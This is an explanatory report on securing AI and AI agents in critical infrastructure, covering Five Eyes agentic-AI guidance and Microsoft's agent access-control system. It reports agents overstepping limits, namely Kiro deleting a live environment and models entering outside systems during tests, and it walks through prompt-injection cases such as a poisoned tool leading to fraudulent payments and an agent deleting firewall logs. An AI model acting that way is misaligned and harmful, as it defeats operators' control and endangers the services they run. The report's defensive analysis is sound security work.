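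The line between making a safety decision and informing one is less clear. The agencies accept that language models can support decisions and help plan maintenance. Suppose a model summarises 200 alarms for a control-room operator and leaves out a critical one. The operator still makes the decision, but the omission may determine it. The agencies warn that operators who rely too much on AI can miss critical safety information that the AI misses. The utility should therefore keep the full alarm list on the screen and have critical alarms come directly from the control system.

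### AI that arrives inside the equipment

An operator may acquire AI without intending to. Equipment makers are building models into their devices, including some that predict changes in power grid frequency. CISA and its partners expect more devices to include AI that can change how equipment is controlled. If the utility's new generator controller needs its maker's cloud service to work, it may create the same kind of standing connection that the utility avoided in its own design.

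The agencies advise operators to settle several points with the vendor:

- The vendor should describe every AI feature and list the device's software components, including where it hosts any AI models.
- The operator should ask whether the product can work on its own premises, or at least without a constant connection to the internet or the vendor's cloud.
- A data policy should cover where the vendor stores operating data, how the data travels and whether the vendor may train models on it.
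- The vendor should tell the operator if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.
- The operator should control when AI features are on or off.

Training on operating data deserves particular attention because removing what a model has learned is much harder than deleting a vendor's stored files when a contract ends. A voltage or pressure reading may be of little interest a week later, but a model trained on many such readings can retain patterns that reveal how the plant works. Network diagrams and control logic, which ASD's ACSC notes may stay unchanged for 20 years or more, are even more sensitive. CISA and its partners also point out that a foreign vendor may have to obey its own government's orders, even against the customer's interests.

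The right to switch off AI features is of little use if the device stops working without them. The utility could check this before buying by disconnecting a test unit from the internet, turning off the AI, and seeing whether the generator still starts and carries a full load. It should repeat the test after major software updates, which may change what depends on the AI.

Weak bargaining power is a bigger obstacle. When the principles came out, Cybersecurity Dive reported that many infrastructure providers, especially in the water sector, have very small security budgets and no dedicated security staff. A large electricity company may be able to insist on an offline version of a product, but a small water utility may have to choose between the standard contract and another vendor with much the same terms. The utility can use the agencies' advice to decide what to ask for, but the advice is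 voluntary and vendors don't have to agree. Several utilities buying together would have a better chance of getting the terms they want.

### False readings and wrong advice

A data diode transmits false vibration readings as well as true ones. A false reading may lead the AI system to report that a worn bearing is healthy, and the maintenance engineer may then postpone the repair.

Researchers have shown the effect in simulations. Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019), in *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things*, altered the readings from 3 of the 21 sensors in NASA's simulated jet engine data, keeping the false values within the sensors' normal ranges. All three types of prediction model they tested became much less accurate. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, tested a language-model agent that uses failure predictions to decide how urgently an engine needs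 maintenance. Even with protective instructions in the agent's prompt, a sensor attack succeeded 54% of the time. These experiments assume the attacker can already alter sensor data, so they do not show how likely such an attack is at a real plant.

CISA and its partners offer several answers. One is to train staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration or temperature sensor, a voltage reading, or what they can see and hear. This is probably the best answer if the other evidence is independent, since two sensors that report through the same compromised controller may both be wrong. It is much harder for a remote attacker to deceive a technician who uses a handheld vibration meter.

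If technicians inspect the generator only when the AI model issues a warning, they will catch false warnings but miss faults the model failed to detect. The utility would still need some inspections on a fixed schedule, even when the model reports no problem. These inspections offset part of the expected saving, so the utility should include their cost when deciding whether to buy the model.

Another answer is to set safe operating limits. A limit on temperature or speed can protect the generator whatever the AI system recommends, as long as the temperature or speed reading is correct. Limits are less useful for detecting false data, because an attacker can choose values inside them, as Mode and colleagues did. Arunkumar and colleagues found the same weakness in a fixed range for predictions of an engine's remaining life.

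Their alternative compares each prediction with the same engine's recent history. Without a repair, an engine's remaining life should not increase, and it should not fall faster than the engine is used. Before the researchers added this check, an attacker trying to avoid detection could misrepresent a healthy engine in 53% of test cases and hide a failing one in 15%. Afterwards, those figures fell to 5% and zero. With this check and a second one on the agent's decision, the success rate of the sensor attack on the language-model agent fell to 12%. Some attacks through malicious text still worked because the checks did not cover everything an agent writes in a work order.

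The check needs data that a small operator may lack. To keep expected false alarms at or below 5%, the method requires complete histories from at least 19 comparable machines, so a utility with two backup generators would have to get them from the manufacturer or other operators. In the tests, the check sent 2.7% of normal cases to a person. At one prediction a day, that would mean about ten unnecessary reviews a year for each generator, which may go several years without a real failure. Staff who have dismissed thirty false alarms may also dismiss a real one. Because false alarms can outnumber real problems in this way, CISA and its partners advise operators to compare the two numbers.

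The agencies also recommend anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns in the data or in the AI's predictions and can find faults that fixed limits miss. But *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which attackers deceived such detectors while controlling only some of the variables, and concludes that good results on clean data are not evidence of resistance to attack. Real attackers must keep their false readings consistent with the physical process, which helps the defender. A detector is therefore more useful when it compares many related measurements, such as a generator's fuel use, temperature and electrical output, than when it monitors one sensor.

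Finally, the agencies rely on people to catch the AI's errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated results and discount contradictory information. In aviation and monitoring tasks, people have missed problems that an automated system failed to flag and followed its incorrect advice.

The bias seems to be weaker among experts doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies with strong evidence of the bias had used online workers who knew little about the task and had little stake in it. Studies of experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence or none. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found an automation bias rate of about 7% and that AI generally improved their performance.

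These findings make human approval more credible as a safeguard, but they may not carry over to predictive maintenance. A pathologist can examine the same slide as the AI and form an independent opinion, but an engineer may see nothing in today's readings that confirms or refutes a failure predicted for next month. According to the survey, predictive tasks can also increase automation bias because they are harder. The engineer's approval adds little unless she has the independent measurements and the time to look at them.

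### Equipment that cannot wait for a person

One-way data flow does not suit an AI system that has to adjust equipment in real time. Suppose the utility wants AI to adjust its pump speeds every few seconds as demand changes. An AI system in the cloud that receives data through a diode cannot send the new speeds back. Opening a return channel would restore the risk that the diode removed, and the round trip to the cloud might take too long anyway.

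Running the model inside the control network avoids the return channel. Some modern controllers can run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads, according to CISA and its partners. The controller could adjust the pumps locally and push its records out for analysis, without a permanent connection to the internet. The utility would still occasionally have to test new versions of the model and install them through the jump host. An attacker who corrupted one of those versions could affect the pumps directly, so the checks on model files from the 2024 guidance matter more here than for a model that only gives advice.

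An operator cannot sensibly approve a change every few seconds, but can approve a range of pump speeds, such as 60% to 80% of full speed, and have a conventional controller reject anything outside it. The AI system would need approval to leave the range or to start or stop a pump. It could still do some harm inside the range, perhaps by changing speed so often that the pump wears out, so the utility should also limit how quickly the speed can change. A fixed range works less well for chlorine, because a dose that is safe at one flow rate may be too high at another. The chlorine limit has to change with the flow, based on a measurement that the AI system cannot alter.

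Fallback is also harder when the AI controls equipment. If the generator model fails, the utility loses a forecast and can return to scheduled inspections. If the pump model fails while demand is rising, the conventional controller has to take over within seconds and without a sudden change in pressure. The utility needs to test that handover with the pumps under load. The principles set no maximum range for AI control and no time limit for the handover, so one utility could let its AI vary pump speed by 5% and another by 50% while both followed the principles.

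## The May 2026 guidance on AI agents

AI agents typically work on the business network, in email, purchasing and records systems, which the December principles barely cover. On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published guidance on these agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes it as the first cyber security guidance specifically on AI agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of those five countries.

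The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task is necessary. If staff at the hypothetical water utility copy every repair request from one system into another, removing one of the systems may be safer than giving an agent logins to both.

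The guidance is for agents in IT environments, mainly those that run on language models. The agencies refer readers to the December principles for governing AI in control networks. The guidance therefore fits the utility's scheduling agent much better than it would fit one that opened valves.

### Five groups of risk

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups:

- Privilege risks come from permissions that are too broad and from identities that attackers can steal or imitate.
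- Design and configuration risks include outside components with more access than they need, and weak separation between agents.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that misread a task, find a harmful shortcut or follow an attacker's instructions.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. One agent's invented answer can become another's input, for example.
- Accountability risks arise because investigators may be unable to work out why an agent acted. The same prompt can produce different actions, and the logs can be enormous and repetitive.

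These groups overlap considerably, and most of the agencies' hypothetical cases involve several at once. Access control relates most directly to privilege, which the agencies discuss first.

An agent can end up with too much access through a configuration mistake, an overly broad grant or a role that includes more permissions than anyone intended. For example, the utility might give its scheduling agent the maintenance supervisor role so that it can open work orders. If supervisors can also delete old orders and read staff medical notes, so can the agent. An attacker who takes over one agent can extend this excess access by influencing any other agent that acts on its messages without checking them.

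The agencies consider identity just as important as privilege. An attacker who steals an agent's key can send commands to the purchasing system without involving the language model, so training the model to refuse suspicious requests does not help. Better protection for the key would prevent this, but it would not stop an attacker from manipulating the real agent. Narrow permissions limit the damage in both cases.

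### From a minor tool to a fraudulent payment

The agencies' main example of privilege risk is an invented company that uses an agent to manage purchase approvals and communicate with vendors. To save its staff trouble, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files. It reviews these permissions only when it installs the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's outputs and treat its actions as trustworthy.

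An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, such as a currency converter. The company had little reason to guard the tool closely, since it could not pay anyone by itself. But the agent reads the tool's output and can make payments. The attacker uses carefully worded requests and gets the agent to alter contracts and approve payments.

No alert goes off. The logs show the purchasing agent changing contracts and approving payments, which is its job, so the company takes longer to notice the fraud. An auditor who checked only whether the agent had permission for each action would find nothing wrong.

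### The confused deputy

The purchasing agent is a confused deputy because the attacker could not approve payments but could get the agent to approve them. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which described an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there. That directory also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

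According to Hardy, the compiler acted on two kinds of authority, the customer's and its own, and had no way to keep them apart. Tymshare tried adding rules, but each new permission opened holes in previously secure programs, and each new restriction broke programs that people legitimately used. The conditions for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy's solution was a "capability", a token that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The customer would have to give the compiler a token for the debugging file. A customer without access to the billing records would have no token for them. The compiler would use its own token only for the statistics.

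Capabilities solve less of the problem for an AI agent. Tymshare's compiler always used the customer's file for debugging and its own for statistics, because a programmer had written it that way. A language model chooses which permission to use after reading text, some of which may come from an attacker. If the purchasing agent holds a token for paying suppliers while it reads a malicious message, it may follow the message's instructions and use that token. The agent is safer if it holds only the permissions for its current task, and safer still if it cannot pay anyone while it reads text from strangers.

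### An identity for each agent

The agencies recommend that developers give each agent its own cryptographic identity. In a common arrangement, the agent holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and other systems hold a matching public key that lets them check the agent's signatures but not forge them. When the scheduling agent orders a pump seal, the purchasing system sends it a random number to sign. Someone who recorded last week's signature cannot reuse it, because the number changes each time. The agencies advise requiring fresh proof of identity before every privileged action.

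The agencies recommend that agents communicate over mutual TLS, a protocol in which both programs prove their identities before exchanging data. The agencies say this prevents a sender from later denying a request. However, TLS alone does not leave a signed record of each message, so an operator that needs such evidence should also sign commands, as the agencies separately advise.

Each identity then goes into a registry of approved agents and their roles, and other systems refuse any agent or key that is not in it. Operators should also periodically compare the registry with the agents that are running. At the utility, that might turn up a trial agent that a contractor installed last year and nobody switched off. Some agents can also create sub-agents for part of a task. If the sub-agents share their parent's key, an investigator cannot tell them apart, but if each has its own, operators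 have to keep the registry current with agents that may exist for only a few seconds.

An agent with a strong identity can still follow the wrong instructions. A scheduling agent manipulated by a malicious invoice, for example, still has the correct key. The agencies also recommend attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected code. The manipulated agent would probably pass that check too, because the invoice changed the text the model read, not the code.

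The standards for agents' identities are also unsettled. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked industry how organisations might identify their agents and which standards already existed. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. In August, NIST wrote that many of the weaknesses in current practice had troubled identity systems for decades. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out NIST's design principles in October. For now, a small utility will probably have to accept whatever kind of identity its vendor supports.

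### Permissions for one task at a time

A just-in-time credential is a permission for one task that expires when the task ends. The agencies recommend these credentials for privileged or high-impact actions. The scheduling agent might normally be unable to buy anything. When a repair needs a $200 pump seal, a separate service could let the agent place one order with one supplier, up to $200, within ten minutes. Someone who stole the credential the next day couldn't use it because it would have expired.

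The benefit depends on how the service decides to issue a credential. If it issues one whenever the agent requests it, an attacker who has manipulated the agent can make it request another. The utility could instead require a work order that a supervisor has approved, which the agent cannot create by itself.

The agencies also want a central service, a "policy decision point", to check every request when the agent makes it. In another of their invented cases, a customer support agent keeps using approvals it received at startup. An attacker who has compromised its scheduling component can therefore use account functions that should have needed a new check, and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. With a central service, an administrator could withdraw a permission and the next request would fail. If the service fails, however, all the agents stop. This is tolerable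 for a scheduling agent, because staff can book repair crews by telephone.

A fresh check can still produce the wrong answer. If the service checks only whether the purchasing agent may approve payments, it will allow the payment, and the confused deputy attack will succeed. The service also has to verify who originated the request and whether that person could have made it directly. The agencies recommend checking the caller's identity against groups of users or agents, which helps when a person gives the agent an instruction. It helps less when the instruction is hidden in a tool's reply, because the agent may appear to be doing its normal work. In that case, a payment system should check the request against records from outside the agent, such as the original purchase order and proof of delivery.

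The agencies advise restricting agents to an allow list of approved tools and versions, and regularly verifying that those versions are secure. Attackers can publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate one. Agents choose tools by reading their descriptions and choose those with persuasive descriptions more often, so the agencies recommend a standard description format without persuasive language.

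Finally, an agent must not be able to change its own permissions. Otherwise it could remove any of the other limits, whether by mistake or on an attacker's instructions. If it passes permissions to another agent without approval, the agencies want the grant to have an expiry time and a record of who gave what to whom. Operators should also look for indirect routes, because an agent that cannot edit its own role may still be able to ask the IT help desk for more permissions, and a second agent there might approve the request automatically.

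### Breaking the chain

The purchasing company could have interrupted the fraud at several points, though no single control would have been certain to work.

| What happens | What could stop it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company gives the agent broad access and reviews it only once | Permission to read contracts and draft payments but not approve them, with regular reviews | Staff widen the permissions again because the limits slow them down |
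| Other agents act on its outputs without checking them | A separate permission check for each agent, and comparison of important outputs with a second source | Both sources contain the same error |
| An attacker compromises a minor tool | An allow list of verified versions, and checks on the text that tools send back | A tool on its supplier's servers changes without a new version number |
| The agent alters contracts and approves payments for the attacker | A just-in-time credential for each approved purchase, and a person's approval for large payments | The person sees only the agent's description of the purchase |
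| The logs look legitimate | Records of the tools and information behind each action, and alerts for unusual payments | The attacker keeps each payment within the normal range |

Narrow permissions are the most dependable of these controls because they do not require anyone to recognise the attack. If the agent could only draft payments, the attacker would have obtained only drafts. But an employee would then have to approve every payment, which is the work the company bought the agent to avoid. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent pay known suppliers up to a small limit and send all other payments to a person for approval. An attacker could then steal only small amounts, and only through payments to a supplier already on the list.

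### The agent that deleted the firewall logs

The same reasoning applies to the agencies' update agent, which carried out a malicious employee's request to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. Its broad permission to write files is harder to narrow than the purchasing agent's access, because security patches often replace files deep inside an operating system. The company could still exclude the logs from that permission. The agencies recommend isolating agents in parts of the network from which they cannot write to logs. The simplest way to do that is probably to copy each log entry immediately to another machine where the agent has no account. If the employee then had the agent delete the local copy, investigators would still have the other one.

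The company could also check the employee's authority separately for each part of the request, which would allow the patch and refuse the deletion. The agencies advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The reviewer has to be someone other than the employee who made the request, and needs to see the actual command, because a request to "clean up the firewall logs" sounds like routine maintenance.

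Just-in-time credentials would have made little difference here. The employee asked for the patch and the deletion in a single request, so temporary permission to write files for the patch could have covered the deletion too. A time limit helps against someone who steals a credential and uses it later. When the harmful action is part of the same job, the company needs limits on which files the agent can change.

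### Increasing access in phases

The agencies advise organisations to start an agent with little access and increase it gradually. At first, the utility's scheduling agent might read repair requests and suggest bookings for a person to enter. If the suggestions were good, the utility could then let the agent book crews itself, and later order parts up to a spending limit. The utility would take permissions away after a failure.

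The agencies set no minimum period or maximum error rate for moving to the next phase. A good record in one phase is limited evidence about the next. Three months of sensible suggestions would show that the agent understands repair requests, but not how it would respond to a fraudulent invoice once it could spend money. Before giving the agent a new permission, the utility should test it with that permission on a copy of the purchasing system, including with messages designed to mislead it.

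Some actions should require a person's approval however good the agent's record is. The agencies' examples are system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. The operator or designer must decide which actions need this approval, because an agent might classify a dangerous action as routine. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents. This offers less protection if the agents all use the same language model, because a message that misleads one may mislead the rest.

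Approval rules and narrow permissions also matter when there is no attacker. As Johnson reported, models from several companies entered real outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026, which is evidence that agents can exceed their task unprompted. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. These include least privilege and, where possible, a strict allow list for network access.

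### Low-risk tasks and mission-critical work

The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, but they open the same document by stating that agents increasingly support mission-critical capabilities in infrastructure and defence. CISA (2026) also described agents in its notice of the publication as "increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments". An operator that already relies on an agent for important work might reasonably ask whether to switch it off.

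The agencies' own summaries differ on this point. ASD's ACSC (2026) tells organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks. The American announcement, which appears in HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*, advises them to "begin with" low-risk uses. The utility's agent should never handle anything important under the Australian wording, but the American wording might allow it to after a successful trial.

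In their conclusion, the agencies justify this advice by saying that security practices, evaluation methods and standards for agents are still immature. Until these mature, they say, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. On this view, the advice is a temporary limit, and the remark about mission-critical work describes what organisations are already doing.

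That answer is fair and consistent with the rest of the document. Recommendations such as human approval for high-impact actions would be of little use if every reader kept to low-risk tasks. The agencies seem to expect many organisations to go further, and to want them to have some protection when they do. But the agencies should have said so, and should have explained how operators can safely withdraw an agent from important work.

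"Low-risk" also needs a clearer definition. The agencies advise classifying an agent's actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but give no thresholds. The utility would do well to classify individual permissions this way, because a task's name can be misleading. For example, scheduling repairs sounds harmless, but an agent that can cancel a repair visit to a failing chlorine pump could endanger the water supply.

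### A long list with no ranking

Mayer Brown counts more than 100 recommendations in the 30-page guidance. The agencies narrow the list by marking which sections are for developers, vendors and operators, but they do not rank the recommendations. Advice to build AI literacy across the organisation has the same status as advice to keep agents from changing their own permissions. A large electricity company can assign a team to work through all the recommendations, but a water utility with one IT employee may never finish them, so the order it follows matters a great deal.

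The agencies also report no tests of how well the measures work. They attribute this to existing methods for evaluating agents' security, which give different results in different scenarios, can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions. They conclude that reliable validation is "nearly impossible" where these gaps remain. They add that testing each component separately is not enough, because risks often emerge from interactions between models, people and tools.

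This is a good reason not to publish a single figure for how secure an agent is, but a weaker reason to report no tests at all, because many of the recommended controls are ordinary software whose behaviour is easy to check. A tester can find out whether an expired credential still works, or whether an agent can write to its own log, without predicting what a language model will do. Security teams also have long experience with least privilege and separate identities in other systems, and the agencies build on it. Evidence is missing on how much these controls reduce successful attacks on agents and how much useful work they prevent. Descriptions of working systems, such as the one Microsoft uses for agents in its network operations, can supply some of it.

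The agencies do not rank their recommendations, but they say that an agent's privileges directly determine its risk. This suggests that a small utility should start by removing every permission the scheduling agent does not need, including any power to change its own access. It should then move the logs to where the agent cannot access them and require a person's approval for anything that staff cannot easily undo. The IT employee could test much of this in an afternoon by logging in with the agent's account and trying to delete a log entry, email an unknown address and order a $50,000 pump.

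## Microsoft's access system for AI agents in network operations

The May guidance included no test results. Two months later, six Microsoft employees published *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a system that had controlled more than 20 AI agents for eight months. The agents help run network equipment in hundreds of data centres. They use more than 30 tools and work with 123 people.

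A companion paper, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), explains what such agents do. When a router or firewall fails, one agent classifies the incident and another works out the likely cause and writes a repair plan. A third carries out the plan, and a fourth checks that the repair worked. Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood failures without human help, in minutes instead of hours.

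Faults can spread through a network within seconds, so a cloud company has good reason to let agents act quickly. But one wrongly configured device can cause a regional outage for millions of users. Malik and colleagues reject two common approaches to this problem. Restricting agents to a read-only sandbox makes them less useful, and giving them the same privileges as the people they serve makes their mistakes too damaging.

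Amazon's cloud business seems to have had the second problem in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a *Financial Times* report that engineers had let an AI tool called Kiro make some changes. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, which disrupted a service for 13 hours. It had its operator's permissions, and nobody else had to approve the change. Amazon denies that AI was the cause and blames "misconfigured access controls". It says the event affected only a cost-tracking service in one region. In both accounts, someone had permissions that were too broad.

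### Compound identity

In Microsoft's system, each request from an agent carries a compound identity with three parts: a token from the person who delegated the task, the agent's own identity, and the context, such as the incident that prompted the request. The agent can take an action only if the person is allowed to take it and both the agent's role and the context permit it.

Suppose an engineer can read and change routers in three data centres, and asks an agent why one of the data centres is losing traffic. The agent's role lets it read routers in every data centre but change none. The context limits the agent to the data centre with the incident and to ten devices. The agent can therefore read up to ten routers in that data centre. If a colleague with no access to that data centre asked the same agent, the agent could read nothing there.

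Limiting an agent to actions that both the user's permissions and the agent's role allow is a good answer to one form of the confused deputy problem. It would have stopped the malicious employee in the allied agencies' example from having an agent delete the firewall logs, because the employee's own permissions did not cover them. It would probably have stopped Kiro too, even though the engineer had broader permissions than expected, because a role that did not let the agent delete anything would have blocked the command.

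The intersection does not stop an attacker who wants something that all three parts allow. An attacker who hid instructions in an incident report might get the agent to collect router details that the engineer is allowed to see, then copy them into a ticket that many more people can read. The allied agencies recommend giving each agent a separate identity, which would help investigators trace the leak afterwards.

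The design also requires the person to have an active session, which Malik and colleagues acknowledge is a problem for incidents outside working hours. Microsoft could let sessions run overnight, but the agent would then use the authority of someone who is asleep.

### A read request and a write request

After verifying the compound identity, the system checks each request against five layers of rules. The first three are fairly conventional role-based access control. The fourth checks the values in the request, such as the name of the device, and the fifth checks the circumstances of the request. Any layer can block the request, and the system blocks anything that no rule allows.

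The table traces two requests from the agent investigating the lost traffic. The rules are adapted from Malik and colleagues' examples.

| Layer | Rule | Read a router's details | Change the router's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Platform | The requester must belong to an approved security group | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Tool | The agent may use the service that maps the network, but not the one that relays commands to devices | Pass | Pass, because the mapping service also has an update function |
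| 3. Function | The agent may look up devices but not update them | Pass | Refused |
| 4. Parameter | Lookups only in three named data centres, and no updates where the environment's name starts with "prod-" | Pass | Would also refuse, if the router serves customers |
| 5. Execution context | Only during an active incident, and for at most ten devices | Pass | Would pass |

The write request fails at the third layer. If someone gave the agent a wrong role that let it call the update function, the fourth layer's parameter rule would still protect the routers that serve customers. The system also caps each agent's permissions, whatever role it is given.

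Parameter rules matter for reading as well, because an agent that may look up any device could look up all of them and map the entire network. Malik and colleagues found that parameter rules accounted for most refusals throughout the eight months.

These rules compare text, so they are easy to write but also fairly easy to get wrong. For example, a rule that blocks names starting with "prod-" does not protect a customer-facing router labelled "live-east". Malik and colleagues accept that text patterns cannot express every restriction an operator might want.

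In the fourth month, Microsoft switched to having the teams that own the tools write the rules in human-readable files, with colleagues reviewing each change. The median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between rules fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4, though some of that improvement may have come from practice. An approved change takes effect within 30 seconds, which helps when a team withdraws a permission but also means that a permission granted by mistake takes effect quickly. The arrangement depends on every tool team knowing enough about security to write good rules.

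### Why agents leave changes to playbooks

In Microsoft's system, agents can only read from core systems and network devices. To change them, an agent has to hand the task to a suitable playbook, which is a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. Playbooks can have permission to make such changes. Agents may write to monitoring systems and to office and software development systems if the rules for each tool allow it.

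Malik and colleagues justify the difference by how predictable each kind of program is. A playbook takes the same steps every time, so engineers can test those steps before trusting it. Testing an agent gives much less assurance because the agent may respond differently to the same fault next time.

Temporary permissions for configuration changes last at most eight hours, and an agent can use them only through a playbook. The riskiest changes to production systems, which serve customers, need approval from several people for each operation. Agents cannot start that process, however good their record is, because Malik and colleagues argue that an unpredictable program must never authorise its own high-risk actions. An agent that requested approval would not quite be authorising its own action, since people would still decide, but reviewers might receive a stream of plausible requests that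 no engineer had considered. Under Microsoft's rule, at least one person has to think a change is necessary before asking colleagues to approve it.

The companion paper is harder to reconcile with this, because Malik describes an "execution agent" that obtains authorisation, applies repairs to devices and adapts as it sees the results. This agent most likely chooses and starts playbooks, but neither paper states this explicitly. Malik also describes five levels of autonomy. Agents move up by performing well, and at the highest level they can refine their own operating procedures. If those procedures include playbooks, people would need to review each revision, or the playbooks would no longer be fixed and tested.

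An agent can do harm by choosing the wrong playbook, even if the playbook is well tested. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends a similar division between agents and tested routines, but cautions that predictable execution does not guarantee that "the agent selected the correct operation". For example, an agent could mistakenly use a playbook meant for faulty routers to take a healthy one out of service. An agent that can start playbooks therefore has more power than the label "read-only" suggests. To limit the harm, Malik's architecture checks before each repair whether the network has enough spare capacity to lose the device and whether other work in progress would make a failure worse.

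Other companies have similarly kept the final decision away from the agent. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) describes Confucius, which has been in operation for two years with more than 60 applications and validates a workflow before any step that may change the network. In the experimental system OSS-GPT, a person must approve every operation that creates, updates or deletes something. Full autonomy still seems to be rare. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey published in May, examined 28 records of language models in network and cloud operations. Only 13 were operational systems, and none showed broad control without people.

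### Testing the results

Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised writes in eight months. They detected 47 attempts at privilege escalation (gaining more access than the rules allowed), and the system blocked them all. A check took 3.2 milliseconds on average, and 99% of checks finished within 8.1 milliseconds. The system wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, which would be one or two a day, given about 450 agent operations daily.

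The figures for delay and mistaken refusals are the most useful, because they suggest that an operator can check every request in detail without making its agents slow or obstructive. The security figures are weaker evidence. They come from people evaluating their own system, with no comparison group of agents running without it.

The absence of unauthorised writes largely follows from the design. The rules that deny agents any write to core systems also define which writes count as unauthorised, so one would be counted only if the software failed to enforce a rule and somebody noticed. A harmful change made through an approved playbook would not count. Malik reports that fewer than 5% of automated repairs were unnecessary and that none of these had an effect customers could see. If the same ceiling applied to the 1,474 playbook runs in the later paper, up to 73 might have been unnecessary,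 and none of them would have counted as an unauthorised write.

Forty-seven blocked attempts are also a small sample. If each attempt had an independent chance p of succeeding, the probability that all 47 would fail is (1 − p)^47, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 6%. The results are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a system that lets through about one attempt in 16. The attempts may not have been independent, either. If one confused agent made the same forbidden request 20 times, those requests were closer to one test than to 20.

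The 47 are also only the attempts that Microsoft detected. Attempts are easiest to detect when the system refuses them, so any that succeeded quietly would probably be missing from the total. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A thorough search here would mean hiring outside testers to attack the system, then comparing their records with the system's logs. Malik and colleagues report no such exercise.

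The paper also doesn't define what counted as an attempt. It says that agents regularly try to use tools outside their permitted set because the language model hallucinates abilities it doesn't have. With more than 20 agents over eight months, that probably happened more than 47 times, so the count must have used a narrower definition. Refusals declined over the period, and the paper attributes this to the agents learning their limits. The decline could equally have come from teams loosening their rules.

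The figures for volume are also hard to reconcile. The abstract describes the agents and playbooks as "processing thousands of operations daily", while the results table gives 450 agent operations a day. Malik and colleagues also count 3,558 agent messages and 1,474 playbook runs in a "measurement period" of unstated length. If that period was the full eight months, there were about 15 messages and six playbook runs a day. Fifteen messages could produce 450 operations if each led to about 30 requests to tools. But to reach even 2,000 operations a day in total, each playbook run would have to include about 250 operations. That is possible if a playbook works through a long list of devices. Otherwise, the measurement period was shorter or the abstract includes other activity. The figure of 450 a day is safer for judging the agents.

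### Four approaches to agent access control

Microsoft's design is strong in some areas and thin in others. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey published in November, sorts recent research into four approaches that work best together. The examples in the third column come from the survey.

| Approach | What it settles | Example | Microsoft's version |
|---|---|---|---|
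| Policy | What the rules should allow | MiniScope selects the permissions that an agent's proposed plan needs | Rules written by each tool's owners |
| Identity and delegation | Who is acting, and on whose behalf | AIP ties a permission to a specific action with a signed credential | Compound identity |
| Action enforcement | Which operations go ahead | Progent checks each request to a tool and the values in it | Five layers of checks, with playbooks for changes |
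| Information flow | What data may influence, and where it may go | CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from | Some cleaning of inputs and filtering of outputs |

Microsoft's rules determine what an agent may do but not which of several permitted plans it should choose. Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege has to begin with the choice of plan. An agent looking for the cause of lost traffic could read the three routers nearest the fault or all ten that the rules allow. Both plans comply, but the first exposes less if something goes wrong. They suggest that an agent look for a plan that meets the required quality within its existing permissions, and ask for more only if it finds none. It should also weigh how much access each qualifying plan uses.

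They also point out that separate limits on each agent can fail to limit the agents' combined effect. In their example, a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the main agent delegates the job to two others that may each buy one. Both obey their limits, and the user ends up with two items. In a network, two agents might each start a playbook that takes one of a pair of backup routers out of service. Malik's check for other work in progress should catch this if the system checks and reserves the spare capacity in a single step. Otherwise, both checks may run before either playbook starts, and both may pass.

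*Securing AI Agents* (Ganie, 2025) is an earlier, narrower proposal for industrial companies. Its prototype has three roles for the people who use an agent: administrator, user and client. Of 200 simulated sessions, 50 contained unauthorised requests. The roles blocked 44 of these, and adding a two-step login raised that to 49. Without access control, 22 of 30 prompt injections succeeded. Six succeeded with roles, and one with both roles and the two-step login.

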